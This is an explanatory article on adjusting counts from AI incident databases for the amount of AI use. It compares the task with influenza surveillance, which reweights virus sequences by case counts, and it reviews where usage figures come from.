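# Adjusting AI incident counts for usage: what influenza-style reweighting can and cannot correct

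## What an AI incident count records

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. Examples include a robotaxi driving into a flooded road and a lawyer filing a brief that cites cases a chatbot invented. Several organisations keep public databases of incidents, and journalists, regulators and researchers use the totals as a rough measure of how much damage AI does. But a product can have many entries because it is dangerous, because many people use it, or because newspapers tend to report its failures.

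One remedy is to divide the count by the amount of use, as transport statisticians do. The AI Incident Database cites the example of aviation, where fatalities per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. Influenza surveillance offers a more elaborate model. Laboratories sequence only some of the viruses that make people ill, and analysts then weight each sequence by the number of cases it represents. Whether a similar adjustment would work for AI depends first on what an entry in an incident database is.

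### How the two main databases collect entries

*The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) traces the AI Incident Database (AIID) to a 2018 spreadsheet. The database opened to the public in November 2020, and a nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, runs it. Anyone may submit a source, usually a news article, and human editors decide what to do with it. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 5,866 submissions in the first half of 2026, and 123 named contributors sent 4,932 of them. Most contributors send in an article when they happen to read about an incident. Much of what the database holds therefore depends on what a fairly small group of people read.

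*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged event of harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played an important part. When deciding what to accept, the editors look for a specific event with an identifiable AI system, harm beyond ordinary inconvenience, and at least one source that supports the essentials. They also apply a but-for test, asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. They do not rule on whether the allegation is true.

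"Near harm" has a narrow meaning here. If a bank employee stops the victim of a voice-cloning scam who is about to transfer money, the event counts, because something outside the AI system prevented the loss. If a robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts itself down, the event usually does not count. A chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relied on does not count either. An invented citation that a lawyer catches in a private draft is also excluded, but it becomes an incident once the lawyer files it in court. Hazards that have not yet led to an event, such as a newly discovered vulnerability that no attacker has used, go into a separate category called "issues".

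The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) belongs to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of 38 countries, and it works very differently. Software does the daily selection, in steps that the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* lists:

1. A news platform called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and clusters those that cover the same happening. AIM takes the clusters with AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day.
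2. A small language model discards the clusters that look irrelevant. A larger one sorts the remainder into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models then classify the individual articles in each cluster, and the most common label among the articles overrides the original one.
4. The pipeline compares the summary of each new event with the ten most similar summaries already in AIM, and a further model judges whether they describe the same thing.

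The pipeline handles events between one and four days old. An article that appears later is likely to enter the database as a new event.

The OECD defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm, including violations of rights and disruption of critical infrastructure. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a hazard. This definition of an incident is stricter than the AIID's, since a near miss should count as a hazard, but in practice the label depends on how a language model classifies news reports. In November 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed an attempted voice-cloning fraud in the Greek town of Kastoria as an incident, although the targets lost nothing. It also listed a twelve-hour outage of Microsoft services as an incident, although Microsoft denied that AI had caused the failure. The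 AIID's editors ordinarily exclude outages unless someone documents serious consequences. The hazards listed that week included United Nations talks about autonomous weapons, which would hardly count as an event under the AIID's definition.

### Incidents, reports and harms

A report is a single record of an incident, such as a news article, a court filing or a regulator's notice, and one incident may have several reports. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance. A local newspaper covers the obstruction, and months later a regulator opens an investigation into it. The regulator's notice is added to the existing incident, so the incident count stays at one. The AI Incident Database's *Enterprise AI systems* page lists 34 reports for the entry on Amazon's experimental hiring tool, which allegedly ranked women below men.

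It is easy to confuse incidents with reports of incidents. In June 2026, the reviewer for eDiscovery Today's *The AI Incident Database* (2026) found at least 1,500 incidents on the site but 6,330 search results. Of those results, 5,927 were reports of incidents, or roughly four for each incident. The other 403 were issues, which the reviewer had assumed made up the whole surplus. A claim of "6,000 AI harms" based on this database therefore counts news coverage rather than incidents.

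Counting incidents instead of reports removes most of that inflation, but it doesn't show how many harms each incident contains. In July 2026 the platform Discord reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake after its automated moderation misjudged harmless images. The AIID records this as one incident. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, discuss a harder case, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The whole affair could be counted as one incident, or each family's ordeal as a separate one, and the editors see a real tension between the two approaches. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, pointed out that manually reviewing every repeated failure would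 soon overwhelm the editors, and proposed filing close repeats as "variants" of a known incident.

AIM tends to err the other way, by overcounting. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for US cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained. They still think such a database gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, because so much goes unreported that some double counting hardly matters. That seems right for the overall level, but duplicates could distort a comparison between two products, since they may not be spread evenly across both.

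### The totals so far

The most widely quoted yearly figures come from the AI Index, an annual Stanford University report that draws on the AIID. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) gives the series as 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, growth of about 55% each year.

For 2026, the nearest substitute is the rate at which the AIID's editors add records. Record numbers ran from 1153 at the start of the August to October 2025 batch (Atherton, 2025, *AI Incident Roundup*) to 1618 at the end of July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). That makes 466 new records in twelve months, with 101 in the first three months and 148 in the last three.

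The figure of 466 counts records by the date they were entered, regardless of when the harm occurred, so comparing it with 362 does not show that harm went up again. Between May and July 2026, the editors added a wrongful arrest in Maryland from June 2021 and a cryptocurrency scam dated January 2020. Additions like these also change the totals for past years, which is why Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that its published series may differ from the database's latest figures.

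The same batch shows how much incident counts depend on where people look. At least 15 of its 148 records concern Kosovo. Atherton had noticed reports of AI-generated videos around the country's election, so he turned to the local press and worked backwards through earlier cases that foreign media had mostly ignored. He says that such clusters do not measure how often harm occurs in a place. If he had looked into Albania instead, the country figures would be different even though AI systems had behaved the same way.

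When Mengesha and colleagues compared the two databases, the AIID had 1,460 incidents, while AIM had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. By mid-November 2026, AIM had about 19,051 incidents and hazards combined. The two databases probably draw on much of the same news, so the sixfold gap in incidents must come largely from how each one selects, splits and labels events.

The OECD does plot one adjusted figure, incidents and hazards as a share of all AI-related news events, and notes that this share has fallen even as the incidents seem to get more attention. But the denominator is press coverage of AI, so the share would fall if newspapers published twice as many articles about AI company earnings, even if AI had become no safer.

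### Exposure, harm rate and reporting fraction

Mengesha and colleagues say that a raw count combines three things: how much people use the systems, how often a given amount of use leads to harm, and how likely an incident is to be noticed and reported. We can separate these with some notation for one deployment over a fixed period. A deployment here means an AI product as people use it in a given place or setting.

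- Exposure, *E*, is the amount of use that gives harm a chance to occur. Depending on the product it might be miles, users or conversations.
- The harm rate, *h*, is the number of true harms per unit of exposure.
- The reporting fraction, *p*, is the share of true harms that ends up in the database.

If *R* stands for the number of recorded incidents, then

*R* = *E* · *h* · *p*.

The identity *R* = *E* × *h* × *p* holds by definition. If *H* is the true number of harms, then *h* = *H*/*E* and *p* = *R*/*H*, so *E* and *H* cancel, leaving *R*. "Harm" has to cover everything the database admits, including near harms, and the analyst has to fix the unit in advance. If the unit is one wrongly banned user, a single entry covering 8,000 of them makes *p* very small. Duplicate entries raise *p*, and enough of them could push it above one, in which case it is no longer a share in the ordinary sense.

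Dividing the count by exposure gives the report rate:

*R*/*E* = *h* · *p*.

In a hypothetical chatbot's first year, people hold 10 million conversations with it. Two in every 100,000 conversations end in harm, for a total of 200 harms, and 5% of those reach the database, for a total of 10 incidents. The next year, the database shows 20 incidents. Any of the following would produce that number.

| What changed | Exposure (conversations) | Harms per 100,000 | True harms | Reporting fraction | Recorded incidents | Incidents per million conversations |
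|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 10 million | 2 | 200 | 5% | 10 | 1 |
| Use doubled | 20 million | 2 | 400 | 5% | 20 | 1 |
| Harm rate doubled | 10 million | 4 | 400 | 5% | 20 | 2 |
| Reporting fraction doubled | 10 million | 2 | 200 | 10% | 20 | 2 |
| Use quadrupled, harm rate halved | 40 million | 1 | 400 | 5% | 20 | 0.5 |

The policy implications differ greatly, as *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) argues about doubled counts in general. A chatbot whose harm rate has doubled needs fixing. If only the reporting fraction doubled, the product is as safe as before and the public knows more about it. In the last row, the harm rate per conversation halved, but the number of people harmed and the incident count both doubled.

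The right-hand column divides reports by usage, which corrects for growth in use. The report rate stays at 1 when only use has doubled, and falls when the product gets safer. But the rate is 2 both when the harm rate doubles and when the reporting fraction doubles, so we can't distinguish those two cases with usage data, however accurate.

A total for a whole database is harder still to interpret, because it adds up many deployments with separate values for all three quantities:

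*R*(total) = *E*₁*h*₁*p*₁ + *E*₂*h*₂*p*₂ + …

Robotaxis, legal research tools and deepfake scams have no common unit of exposure, so dividing the AI Index's 362 incidents by "AI use" does not give a meaningful measure of risk. The yearly total can also rise when people move from a product whose harms seldom make the news to one whose harms often do, even if total use and each product's harm rate stay the same. Adjusting for usage makes more sense for particular deployments that share a unit, such as two robotaxi services or two chatbots.

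Atherton and McGregor ask researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates unless they have a defensible measure of exposure and a clear account of the bias in coverage. The first condition concerns *E* and the second concerns *p*. Usage data are enough to show whether dividing by usage changes which deployments look riskiest. Whether the new order is correct depends on how *p* differs between deployments, which an incident database can't show because it contains nothing about the harms that never reached it.

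## How influenza surveillance corrects for uneven sequencing

Influenza sequencing has uneven gaps too, because some countries read the genetic sequence of a far larger share of their viruses than others do. But influenza researchers, unlike the editors of an incident database, have a separate count of cases that includes the ones nobody sequenced. *Concepts and methods for predicting viral evolution* (Meijers, Ruchnewitz and colleagues, 2024) uses that count to correct for the uneven sequencing.

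Health authorities choose the strains for a seasonal vaccine about nine months before the season starts, so they need to know which viruses are spreading. Researchers track the viruses by clade, a group of strains that descend from a common mutant ancestor. How finely to divide the family tree is partly a matter of judgment. A new clade might begin at a mutation that helps the virus escape immunity, or at a point where its growth visibly speeds up. A clade's frequency is its share of the viruses circulating at a given time.

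Subclade K of influenza A(H3N2), which spread around the world in the 2025/26 season, shows why a global frequency is hard to estimate. Branda, Petrosillo and colleagues (2026), in *Influenza A(H3N2) Subclade K (J.2.4.1)*, report that it made up 97.1% of the 1,335 H3N2 viruses that laboratories characterised in England and 84.8% of the 316 characterised in Beijing. Pooling the two sets would give England about four times as much weight as Beijing, only because its laboratories characterised about four times as many viruses.

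### Sequences and confirmed cases

The sequences come from two public repositories, GenBank and GISAID. After removing incomplete and low-quality entries, Meijers and colleagues have about 40,000 human influenza sequences a year. Each has a collection date and place, and its mutations determine its clade.

The case counts come from FluNet, a World Health Organization tool that countries use to report their laboratory-detected influenza infections each week. It records about 370,000 cases a year from 122 countries, regions and territories. Some laboratories identify only the type of influenza, not the subtype. Meijers and colleagues divide those cases among the subtypes in the proportions found in other positive tests from the same region and time, so the case count for a single subtype is already partly an estimate.

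With 40,000 sequences for 370,000 cases, about one case in nine is sequenced worldwide. If every region had that same sampling depth (the share of its cases whose virus is sequenced), the pooled sequences would represent each region in proportion to its cases, and no correction would be needed. The correction adjusts for regions whose sampling depth differs from the worldwide average.

### The weight, step by step

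For one clade at one point in time, the method works as follows.

1. Sort the sequences by region. Meijers and colleagues use broad zones that roughly follow the WHO's own, and go down to single countries when a question calls for it.
2. Count the region's sequences, *N*ᵣ. A sequence counts in full on the day of its collection and less for dates further away, which smooths out weekly jumps.
3. Count how many of those sequences belong to the clade, *n*ᵣ. The clade's frequency within the region is *x*ᵣ = *n*ᵣ/*N*ᵣ.
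4. Take the region's confirmed cases, *I*ᵣ, from FluNet.
5. Divide cases by sequences to get the weight, *m*ᵣ = *I*ᵣ/*N*ᵣ.
6. Multiply the clade's sequences in each region by that region's weight, add up the results, and divide by the total number of cases, *I*.

The sampling depth is *N*ᵣ/*I*ᵣ, so the weight is its inverse. If laboratories sequence one case in ten, each sequence has a weight of ten, because it stands for itself and for nine cases that nobody sequenced. Multiplying the clade's sequences by the weight therefore estimates how many of the region's confirmed cases belong to the clade:

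*m*ᵣ · *n*ᵣ = (*I*ᵣ/*N*ᵣ) · *n*ᵣ = *I*ᵣ · *x*ᵣ.

Adding the regions together and dividing by all cases gives the weighted global frequency:

*x* = Σ *m*ᵣ*n*ᵣ / *I* = Σ (*I*ᵣ/*I*) · *x*ᵣ.

Without weights, the global frequency is Σ (*N*ᵣ/*N*) · *x*ᵣ, where *N* is the total number of sequences. Weighting replaces each region's share of the sequences, *N*ᵣ/*N*, with its share of the cases, *I*ᵣ/*I*, and leaves the regional frequencies *x*ᵣ unchanged.

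Suppose regions A and B each have 100 confirmed cases, but laboratories sequence 10 of the cases in A and 90 of those in B. The clade is common in A and rare in B.

| | Region A | Region B | Both regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cases | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Sequences | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Sequences that belong to the clade | 5 (50%) | 9 (10%) | 14 (14%) |
| Weight | 10 | 1.11 | |
| Estimated cases of the clade | 50 | 10 | 60 (30%) |

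The raw frequency is 14%, close to B's figure, because nine of every ten sequences come from B. The weighted frequency is 30%, halfway between the two regions' figures, which is correct because they have equal numbers of cases.

The correction makes the estimate noisier. If one more of A's ten sequences had belonged to the clade, the raw frequency would have risen by one percentage point and the weighted frequency by five. A region with very few sequences can therefore swing the global figure by chance. *Post-Pandemic Genomic Diversity and Lineage Turnover of Influenza Viruses in Mexico* leaves out months with fewer than 17 sequences to guard against a similar problem over time. Meijers and colleagues return to weighting regions by their share of the sequences when they fit their model of how fast clades grow, presumably because growth is easier to measure where data are plentiful.

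### The formula as printed

Meijers and colleagues write the last step differently. In their notation the global frequency is

*x* = (1/*m*) · Σ *m*ᵣ*x*ᵣ, with *m* = *I*/*N*.

Here the weight multiplies *x*ᵣ, which looks like the clade's frequency within the region, whereas step 6 above multiplies the number of sequences. In the example, *m* is 200/100 = 2, and the formula gives

(10 × 0.5 + 1.11 × 0.1) / 2 = 2.56.

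A frequency cannot exceed one. The same calculation for all the other viruses gives 3.00, so the two shares add up to 5.56. This happens because calculating *x*ᵣ already divides by the region's sequence count, and *m*ᵣ divides by it again.

The formula works if *x*ᵣ is the region's contribution to the global frequency, which is 5/100 for A and 9/100 for B. It then gives (10 × 0.05 + 1.11 × 0.09)/2 = 0.30, the right answer. The paper's definitions support this reading, since Meijers and colleagues define a strain's frequency as its share of all sequences and sum over all the strains collected in a region to get regional frequencies. But in an earlier equation they multiply the same symbol by the region's cases to estimate how many belong to the clade. That step needs the within-region frequency of 50%, because using 5% would give five cases in region A instead of fifty.

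So this seems to be a slip in notation, and the method is sound. The slip matters to anyone applying the weight to other data, because *m*ᵣ has to multiply counts, or a region's contribution to the global frequency. Fractions within a region need the weight *I*ᵣ/*I*.

### Why the correction is only partial

Meijers and colleagues say that the weights can "flag, and partially correct" differences in sampling depth. They don't explain "partially", but an obvious reason is that FluNet counts an infection only if the patient seeks care, someone takes a sample, a laboratory finds the virus and the country reports the result. The WHO's laboratory network tests between 50,000 and 150,000 samples a week, according to training slides from the CDC, the US public health agency. The number of cases found depends partly on where those tests take place.

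FluNet combines data from several kinds of sources, according to Branda and colleagues. Some data come from sentinel surveillance, in which selected outpatient clinics sample patients systematically and apply a standard definition of the illness. Other data come from hospital tests, outbreak investigations and routine diagnosis, where the counts depend on how readily people see a doctor and how readily doctors test. A third group has no stated source. Branda and colleagues used the counts as reported, without adjusting for population or testing volume, and caution against reading them as direct estimates of incidence.

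By their figures, the northern hemisphere reported more than 11,000 H3N2 cases a week outside sentinel clinics at the peak of the 2025/26 season, while tropical regions often reported fewer than 100. Part of that gap is real, since influenza in the tropics tends to circulate all year without a sharp winter peak, but we can't tell from the counts alone how much of it comes from scarce testing. Whatever the cause, weights based on these counts would give the tropics very little influence on the global frequency.

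Infections are sampled twice. Testing confirms some of them as cases, and laboratories then sequence some of those cases. The weight *m*ᵣ corrects for the second round of sampling but not the first. If FluNet records the same share of infections in every region, that share cancels out of the global frequency. If the share differs between regions, the global frequency is biased, and the direction depends on which region tests less.

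Suppose that region A confirms one infection in 400 and region B one in 100. The 100 cases in A then represent 40,000 infections, and the 100 in B represent 10,000. The clade's true global frequency is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%, so the weighted figure of 30% is still too low, though much closer than the raw 14%. If the testing rates are reversed, A has 10,000 infections and B has 40,000. The true frequency is then 18%, which is closer to the raw figure than to the weighted one. Region B's heavy sequencing had been making up for its light testing, and the weights corrected only for the uneven sequencing.

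The share of infections that testing detects can also change quickly within one country. *Rapid incidence estimation from SARS-CoV-2 genomes reveals decreased case detection in Europe* (Smith, Trofimova and colleagues, 2021) estimates this change during the first year of the Covid pandemic. In May 2020 Denmark let anyone take a test without a referral, but it did not expand its testing capacity until late August. The share detected fell two- to threefold over the summer, probably because people who were not infected used many of the tests, and then rose nearly eightfold as capacity grew. In Switzerland the share rose almost twentyfold between mid-May and the end of October, so a case confirmed at the end of that period represented about one-twentieth as many infections as one confirmed at the start. Detection of influenza probably varies less in an ordinary season, but a confirmed case still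 doesn't always represent the same number of infections.

### Sampling regions evenly or by population

Nextstrain, an open-source project that tracks how viruses evolve, handles uneven sequencing without case counts. *Seasonal influenza circulation patterns and projections for February 2026 to February 2027* (Huddleston, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the project builds the family tree for its influenza reports from a subset of at least 3,000 recent sequences. Up to 2,700 of these are sampled evenly across nine regions outside Europe and across months. No more than 300 come from Europe, which would otherwise dominate. The project's software also samples evenly by default, according to Nextstrain's *Filtering and Subsampling*.

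Huddleston and colleagues estimate clade frequencies differently. They use all the available sequences but make a separate estimate for each region, which avoids having to decide how much each region should count. They do need to weight the regions when they rank candidate vaccines, because each candidate needs a single score. They estimate how well each candidate matches the viruses expected in each region, then average across regions, apparently with equal weight for each.

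Another option is to weight regions by population. Nextstrain's *Use weighted sampling for Asia builds* proposed this for the project's coronavirus analyses, in a draft that its developer marked as not ready to adopt. *Seasonality in the migration and establishment of H3N2 Influenza lineages* (Zinder, Bedford and colleagues, 2014) used population weights to study how influenza moves around the world. It divided each country's weekly FluNet counts by the country's total, which left only the shape of its season, and then combined countries in proportion to population. A country that tests ten times as much therefore gets no extra weight. This method assumes that people everywhere catch influenza equally often, at least over the years as a whole.

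To see how the methods differ, suppose region A in the example has 30 million people and region B has 10 million. The third column of the table below keeps the original case numbers, and the last column gives B 900 cases with the same 90 sequences.

| Method | What sets a region's influence | Global frequency, 100 cases in B | Global frequency, 900 cases in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all sequences | Number of sequences | 14% | 14% |
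| Weight by cases | Confirmed cases | 30% | 14% |
| Sample evenly | Equal for every region | 30% | 30% |
| Weight by population | Number of inhabitants | 40% | 40% |

If the case counts are accurate, weighting by cases gives the right answer in both columns. In the first column, even sampling does too, but only because the two regions happen to have the same number of cases. In the second, both regions sequence one case in ten, so the pooled sequences are already representative and even sampling introduces an error. Weighting by population gives the wrong answer in both columns because infections per head differ between A and B. But if testing is so uneven that case counts are a poor measure of infections, population may be the safer weight. In the earlier variant where A had 40,000 infections and B had 10,000, the population-weighted figure of 40% would have been very close to the true 42%.

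Huddleston and colleagues say that subsampling reduces geographical bias without removing it, and earlier reports in the series give examples. In *Seasonal influenza circulation patterns and projections for September 2025 to September 2026*, Huddleston, Chang and colleagues (2025) estimated that a group of H1N1 viruses was growing fast, but with 67 samples from Denmark and only a handful from elsewhere, they could not yet be sure of its advantage. In the previous year's report, *Seasonal influenza circulation patterns and projections for February 2024 to February 2025*, Huddleston, Bedford and colleagues (2024) had few recent H3N2 sequences from Africa, China, South America or South Asia, and thought they were probably underestimating how many clades circulated there. Weights can't correct for this, because a clade missing from a region's sequences has a count of zero, which stays zero under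 any weight. If a region has no sequences, the weight itself is undefined, because *N*ᵣ is zero.

### Inferring sampling depth from the sequences

Meijers and colleagues mention that differences in sampling depth can also be estimated from how varied a region's sequences are. Viruses pick up random mutations as they spread, so more infections mean more chances for new mutations. The same number of sequences therefore contains more distinct variants when many people are infected than when few are, since viruses from a small number of infections tend to be close relatives and many of their sequences are identical.

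Smith and colleagues turned this into a method for the Covid virus, adapting a formula that the geneticists Khatri and Burt had derived for estimating population size. They sort sequences by date and compare those from each short period with a reference virus. They then count the sequences that differ from it, *k*, and the distinct variants, *h*. Leaving aside an adjustment for the length of the period, they look for the number *φ* that satisfies

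*h* = *φ* · ln(1 + *k*/*φ*).

For instance, 24 distinct variants among 100 mutated sequences imply a *φ* of about 10, while 69 imply a *φ* of about 100. In ten simulated outbreaks, *φ* had a correlation of 0.98 with the true number of infections.

*φ* measures a quantity proportional to the number of infections, but the constant of proportionality is unknown. This matters little when comparing one country in spring with the same country in autumn, as Smith and colleagues did for the Danish and Swiss figures. To derive weights for different regions, an analyst would also have to assume that the constant is the same in all of them. The constant depends on the virus's mutation rate, which should be similar everywhere, and on choices such as how to filter out sequencing errors, which an analyst can keep the same.

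How laboratories choose their samples is harder to control. If they sequence clusters of linked cases during an outbreak, the viruses are nearly identical and *φ* comes out too low. A few people who each infect many others can have the same effect, while large numbers of imported infections that spread no further push the estimate up. The method also loses precision for viruses that mutate slowly. Still, it estimates infections without relying on the number of positive tests, which makes it a useful check on FluNet. (Repeated reports of the same AI incident might allow a similar check.)

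### What the weight requires

Weighting by cases works under two conditions. The first is that the case count does not depend on sequencing and captures a similar share of infections in each region. The count must be independent because the weights correct only for differences between the case count and the number of cases sequenced. If both regions in the example reported only the cases they had sequenced, A would have 10 cases and B 90, every weight would equal one, and the corrected frequency would be the raw 14% again. The count must also measure cases rather than the opportunity for them. Population measures how many people could catch influenza, and the amount of AI use similarly measures the opportunity for incidents.

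The second condition is that the sequences represent the cases in their own region. *2015/16 I‐MOVE/I‐MOVE+ multicentre case‐control study in Europe* (Kissling, Valenciano and colleagues, 2018) was designed to meet both conditions. General practitioners in twelve countries swabbed a systematic sample of patients with influenza-like illness. In nine countries, laboratories then sequenced either all confirmed influenza samples or a random selection. The proportion sequenced could vary, for instance higher early in the season and lower at its peak, but the researchers recorded it for each site and period and weighted each virus by its inverse. They knew the sampling fraction because they had set it themselves, whereas Meijers and colleagues have to reconstruct it from two separate systems.

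Few laboratories choose samples at random for sequencing in routine surveillance. Suppose that region A's laboratory prefers samples from hospital patients, and that the clade causes more severe illness than other viruses. The clade might then make up 50% of the sequences in A but only 20% of the cases. The weighted global frequency would still be 30%, while the true share of confirmed cases would be 15%. The weights would not reveal the error, because region A would still have 100 cases and 10 sequences.

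## Measuring how much each AI system is used

Influenza researchers weight their sequences by case counts. People who study AI incidents rarely have a comparable count of harms, so they rely on usage, which measures the number of chances for harm. But "use" can mean several things, and the companies best placed to measure it publish only part of what they know.

### What to count

Mengesha and colleagues have the analyst write out a question before looking for data. The question states who is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event to count, and over what period. Stating what exposes people to the harm determines the unit of exposure, and choosing any unit means assuming something about how harm arises.

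| Unit | What dividing by it assumes | Where the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| People in the population | Everyone runs the same risk, whether or not they use AI | Few people use AI in some countries and most do in others |
| Active users | Every user runs the same risk, however much they use the product | Some people send one message a month and others send hundreds a day |
| Conversations or messages | Each exchange is a separate chance of harm | Some harms, such as a worsening delusion, build up over months |
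| Tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes | Risk grows with the amount of text | A chatbot that starts giving longer answers will look safer |
| Automated decisions | Each decision about a person is a separate chance of harm | Staff check some decisions carefully and others not at all |
| Miles driven | Risk grows with distance | A mile in a city centre differs from a mile on a motorway |

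All of these units except the first measure what people do with an AI system. They are poor denominators when someone uses AI to attack a third party, because the victim of a deepfake scam may never have used a chatbot. Santoro lists three possible denominators for deepfakes: the number of synthetic files, the number of people who see them, and the number of situations in which a deepfake could do damage. Nobody keeps a register of any of these. For voice-cloning fraud, Mengesha and colleagues use the population at risk, which they call a rather weak denominator. The number of people fraudsters target would be better, but fraudsters don't disclose it and targets seldom report failed attempts.

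Hiring software, by contrast, is known to be widespread. Santoro cites a Harvard Business School report which estimates that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, and that more than 90% of employers with such systems rely on them for the first cut. But these figures count companies, so one that screens 500 applicants counts as much as one that screens 5 million. Adjusting for usage requires the number of individual decisions the software shapes, which neither employers nor vendors have to disclose.

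### Three denominators for one hospital

Santoro's main example is healthcare, where AI systems already influence diagnosis, triage and treatment. He considers three denominators:

- Every output of the model, such as a risk score, whether or not a clinician sees it. One hospital stay can trigger hundreds.
- Every AI-assisted decision, meaning an occasion when the system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds.
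- Every patient encounter in which an AI system is active in any way.

The same harms give a different rate under each measure of use. For example, in one year, two hypothetical hospitals each record 20 adverse events in which an AI system played a part. Hospital A's system scores every patient around the clock, and clinicians see few of the scores. Hospital B's system produces far fewer outputs, but doctors act on many of them.

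| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse events | 20 | 20 |
| Model outputs | 2,000,000 | 100,000 |
| AI-assisted decisions | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Patient encounters | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Events per million outputs | 10 | 200 |
| Events per 10,000 decisions | 10 | 5 |
| Events per 1,000 encounters | 2 | 4 |

Hospital B looks twenty times as dangerous as A per output, twice as dangerous per encounter, and half as dangerous per decision. All three calculations are correct, and which one to use depends on the reader's question. A patient about to be admitted would probably care about the rate per encounter, while someone who wants to know how well doctors and software work together would look at the rate per decision.

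Santoro seems to regard the AI-assisted decision as the most promising unit, because it captures the moment when AI shapes care and because hospitals could log such decisions, though most electronic health records don't yet flag them. Encounters are easier to approximate from existing data, but counting them gives a trivial use of AI the same weight as one that drove the diagnosis. His other warnings also apply outside medicine. Even a perfectly measured rate doesn't show that AI caused the adverse events, because showing that would require a comparison with unassisted care. The rate may also be much higher for some patients than the average suggests, so he wants the denominator broken down by race, gender, insurance status and clinical pathway.

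### Where usage figures come from

No public source counts AI use as a whole. Four organisations publish figures by country for chatbots and other generative AI, and each measures something different.

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during a given period. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The researchers first calculate what proportion of Microsoft's users use AI, using diagnostic data from Windows computers whose owners have not opted out. They then scale the result to the working-age population, adjusting for differences in devices and internet access and for people who use both a computer and a phone. The Windows data cover more than a billion devices, according to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). But in a country where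 most people use AI on their phones, much of the estimate must depend on the scaling.

Microsoft's September 2026 release covers the second quarter of the year. The share of working-age people worldwide who use AI rose from 17.8% to 18.8%, with the United Arab Emirates first at 73.3% and Singapore second at 64.3%, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). 凤凰网's Chinese report *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) gives 40.6% for South Korea, 33.0% for the United States, which stayed in 21st place, and 24.7% for Japan.

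Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, publishes a usage index based on its own product. The index divides a country's share of all use of the Claude.ai website and app by its share of the world's working-age population, so a value above one means more use than population alone would predict. In the 2025 data, the United States accounted for 21.6% of all use, the largest share, followed by India. Index values were highest in Israel, Singapore, Australia, New Zealand and South Korea. Across countries, 1% higher income per head is associated with about 0.7% higher use. The index excludes use of other chatbots and businesses' use of Claude through their own software.

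OpenAI's data come closer to measuring the volume of use. *Signals individual data*, updated in October 2026, draws on a sample of ChatGPT messages from July 2024 to September 2026 and ranks countries by messages sent per person. In an earlier description of the method, OpenAI said it locates users roughly by their internet address, which can be wrong for anyone using a VPN. The sample covers only accounts that individuals manage, so it excludes company accounts, and it also excludes Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. If Codex deletes a customer's database, an incident database can record the event, but the denominator omits the use that led to it, which makes ChatGPT's report rate look too high.

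OpenAI's published map ranks countries, and a rank can't serve as a denominator because it doesn't show how far apart two countries are. Ranks can't show growth either. In OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica climbed the most places in the second quarter, but a country can fall in the ranking while its people send more messages.

The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, published in June 2026, measures use through web traffic. It takes estimates from the analytics firm Similarweb of how many people visited the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini sites, counting each person once even if they visited more than one, and divides by total population. Across the countries in the OECD's AI partnership, the average rose from about 18% in January 2025 to 28% in January 2026, and in Singapore from 36% to 63%. This method misses AI that is built into other software or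 that companies reach through a programming interface, and the estimates are less reliable for small countries. Singapore's 63% is close to Microsoft's figure of 63.4% for the first quarter of 2026, but it implies more users because the OECD's base includes children and pensioners.

### Why the rankings disagree

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) also lists the ranks for the second half of 2025, which is the closest match for Anthropic's data. The top five countries in Anthropic's index are spread widely across Microsoft's list.

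| Country | Rank by Claude use relative to working-age population (Anthropic) | Rank by share of working-age people using generative AI (Microsoft) |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 1 | 12 |
| Singapore | 2 | 2 |
| Australia | 3 | 11 |
| New Zealand | 4 | 7 |
| South Korea | 5 | 18 |

The United Arab Emirates and Norway rank first and third on Microsoft's measure but are not in Anthropic's top five, partly because Claude's users are not typical of chatbot users. Software development is the most common use of Claude in every country Anthropic tracks, so a country with many programmers will probably rank higher on Anthropic's index than on a measure that covers all chatbots.

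Microsoft ranked Japan 48th in the first quarter of 2026 by the share of people who use AI. *Usage Shifts to Broader Demographics*, a third-party summary of OpenAI's figures for that quarter, ranks it 35th by ChatGPT messages per person. The two lists are about the same length, so the difference in rank is real if the summary is accurate. It may be that a smaller share of people use AI in Japan than in the leading countries, but those who use ChatGPT write to it often.

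This is the main weakness of Microsoft's measure as a denominator. Someone who tried a chatbot once during the quarter counts the same as someone who used it all day. The volume of use is

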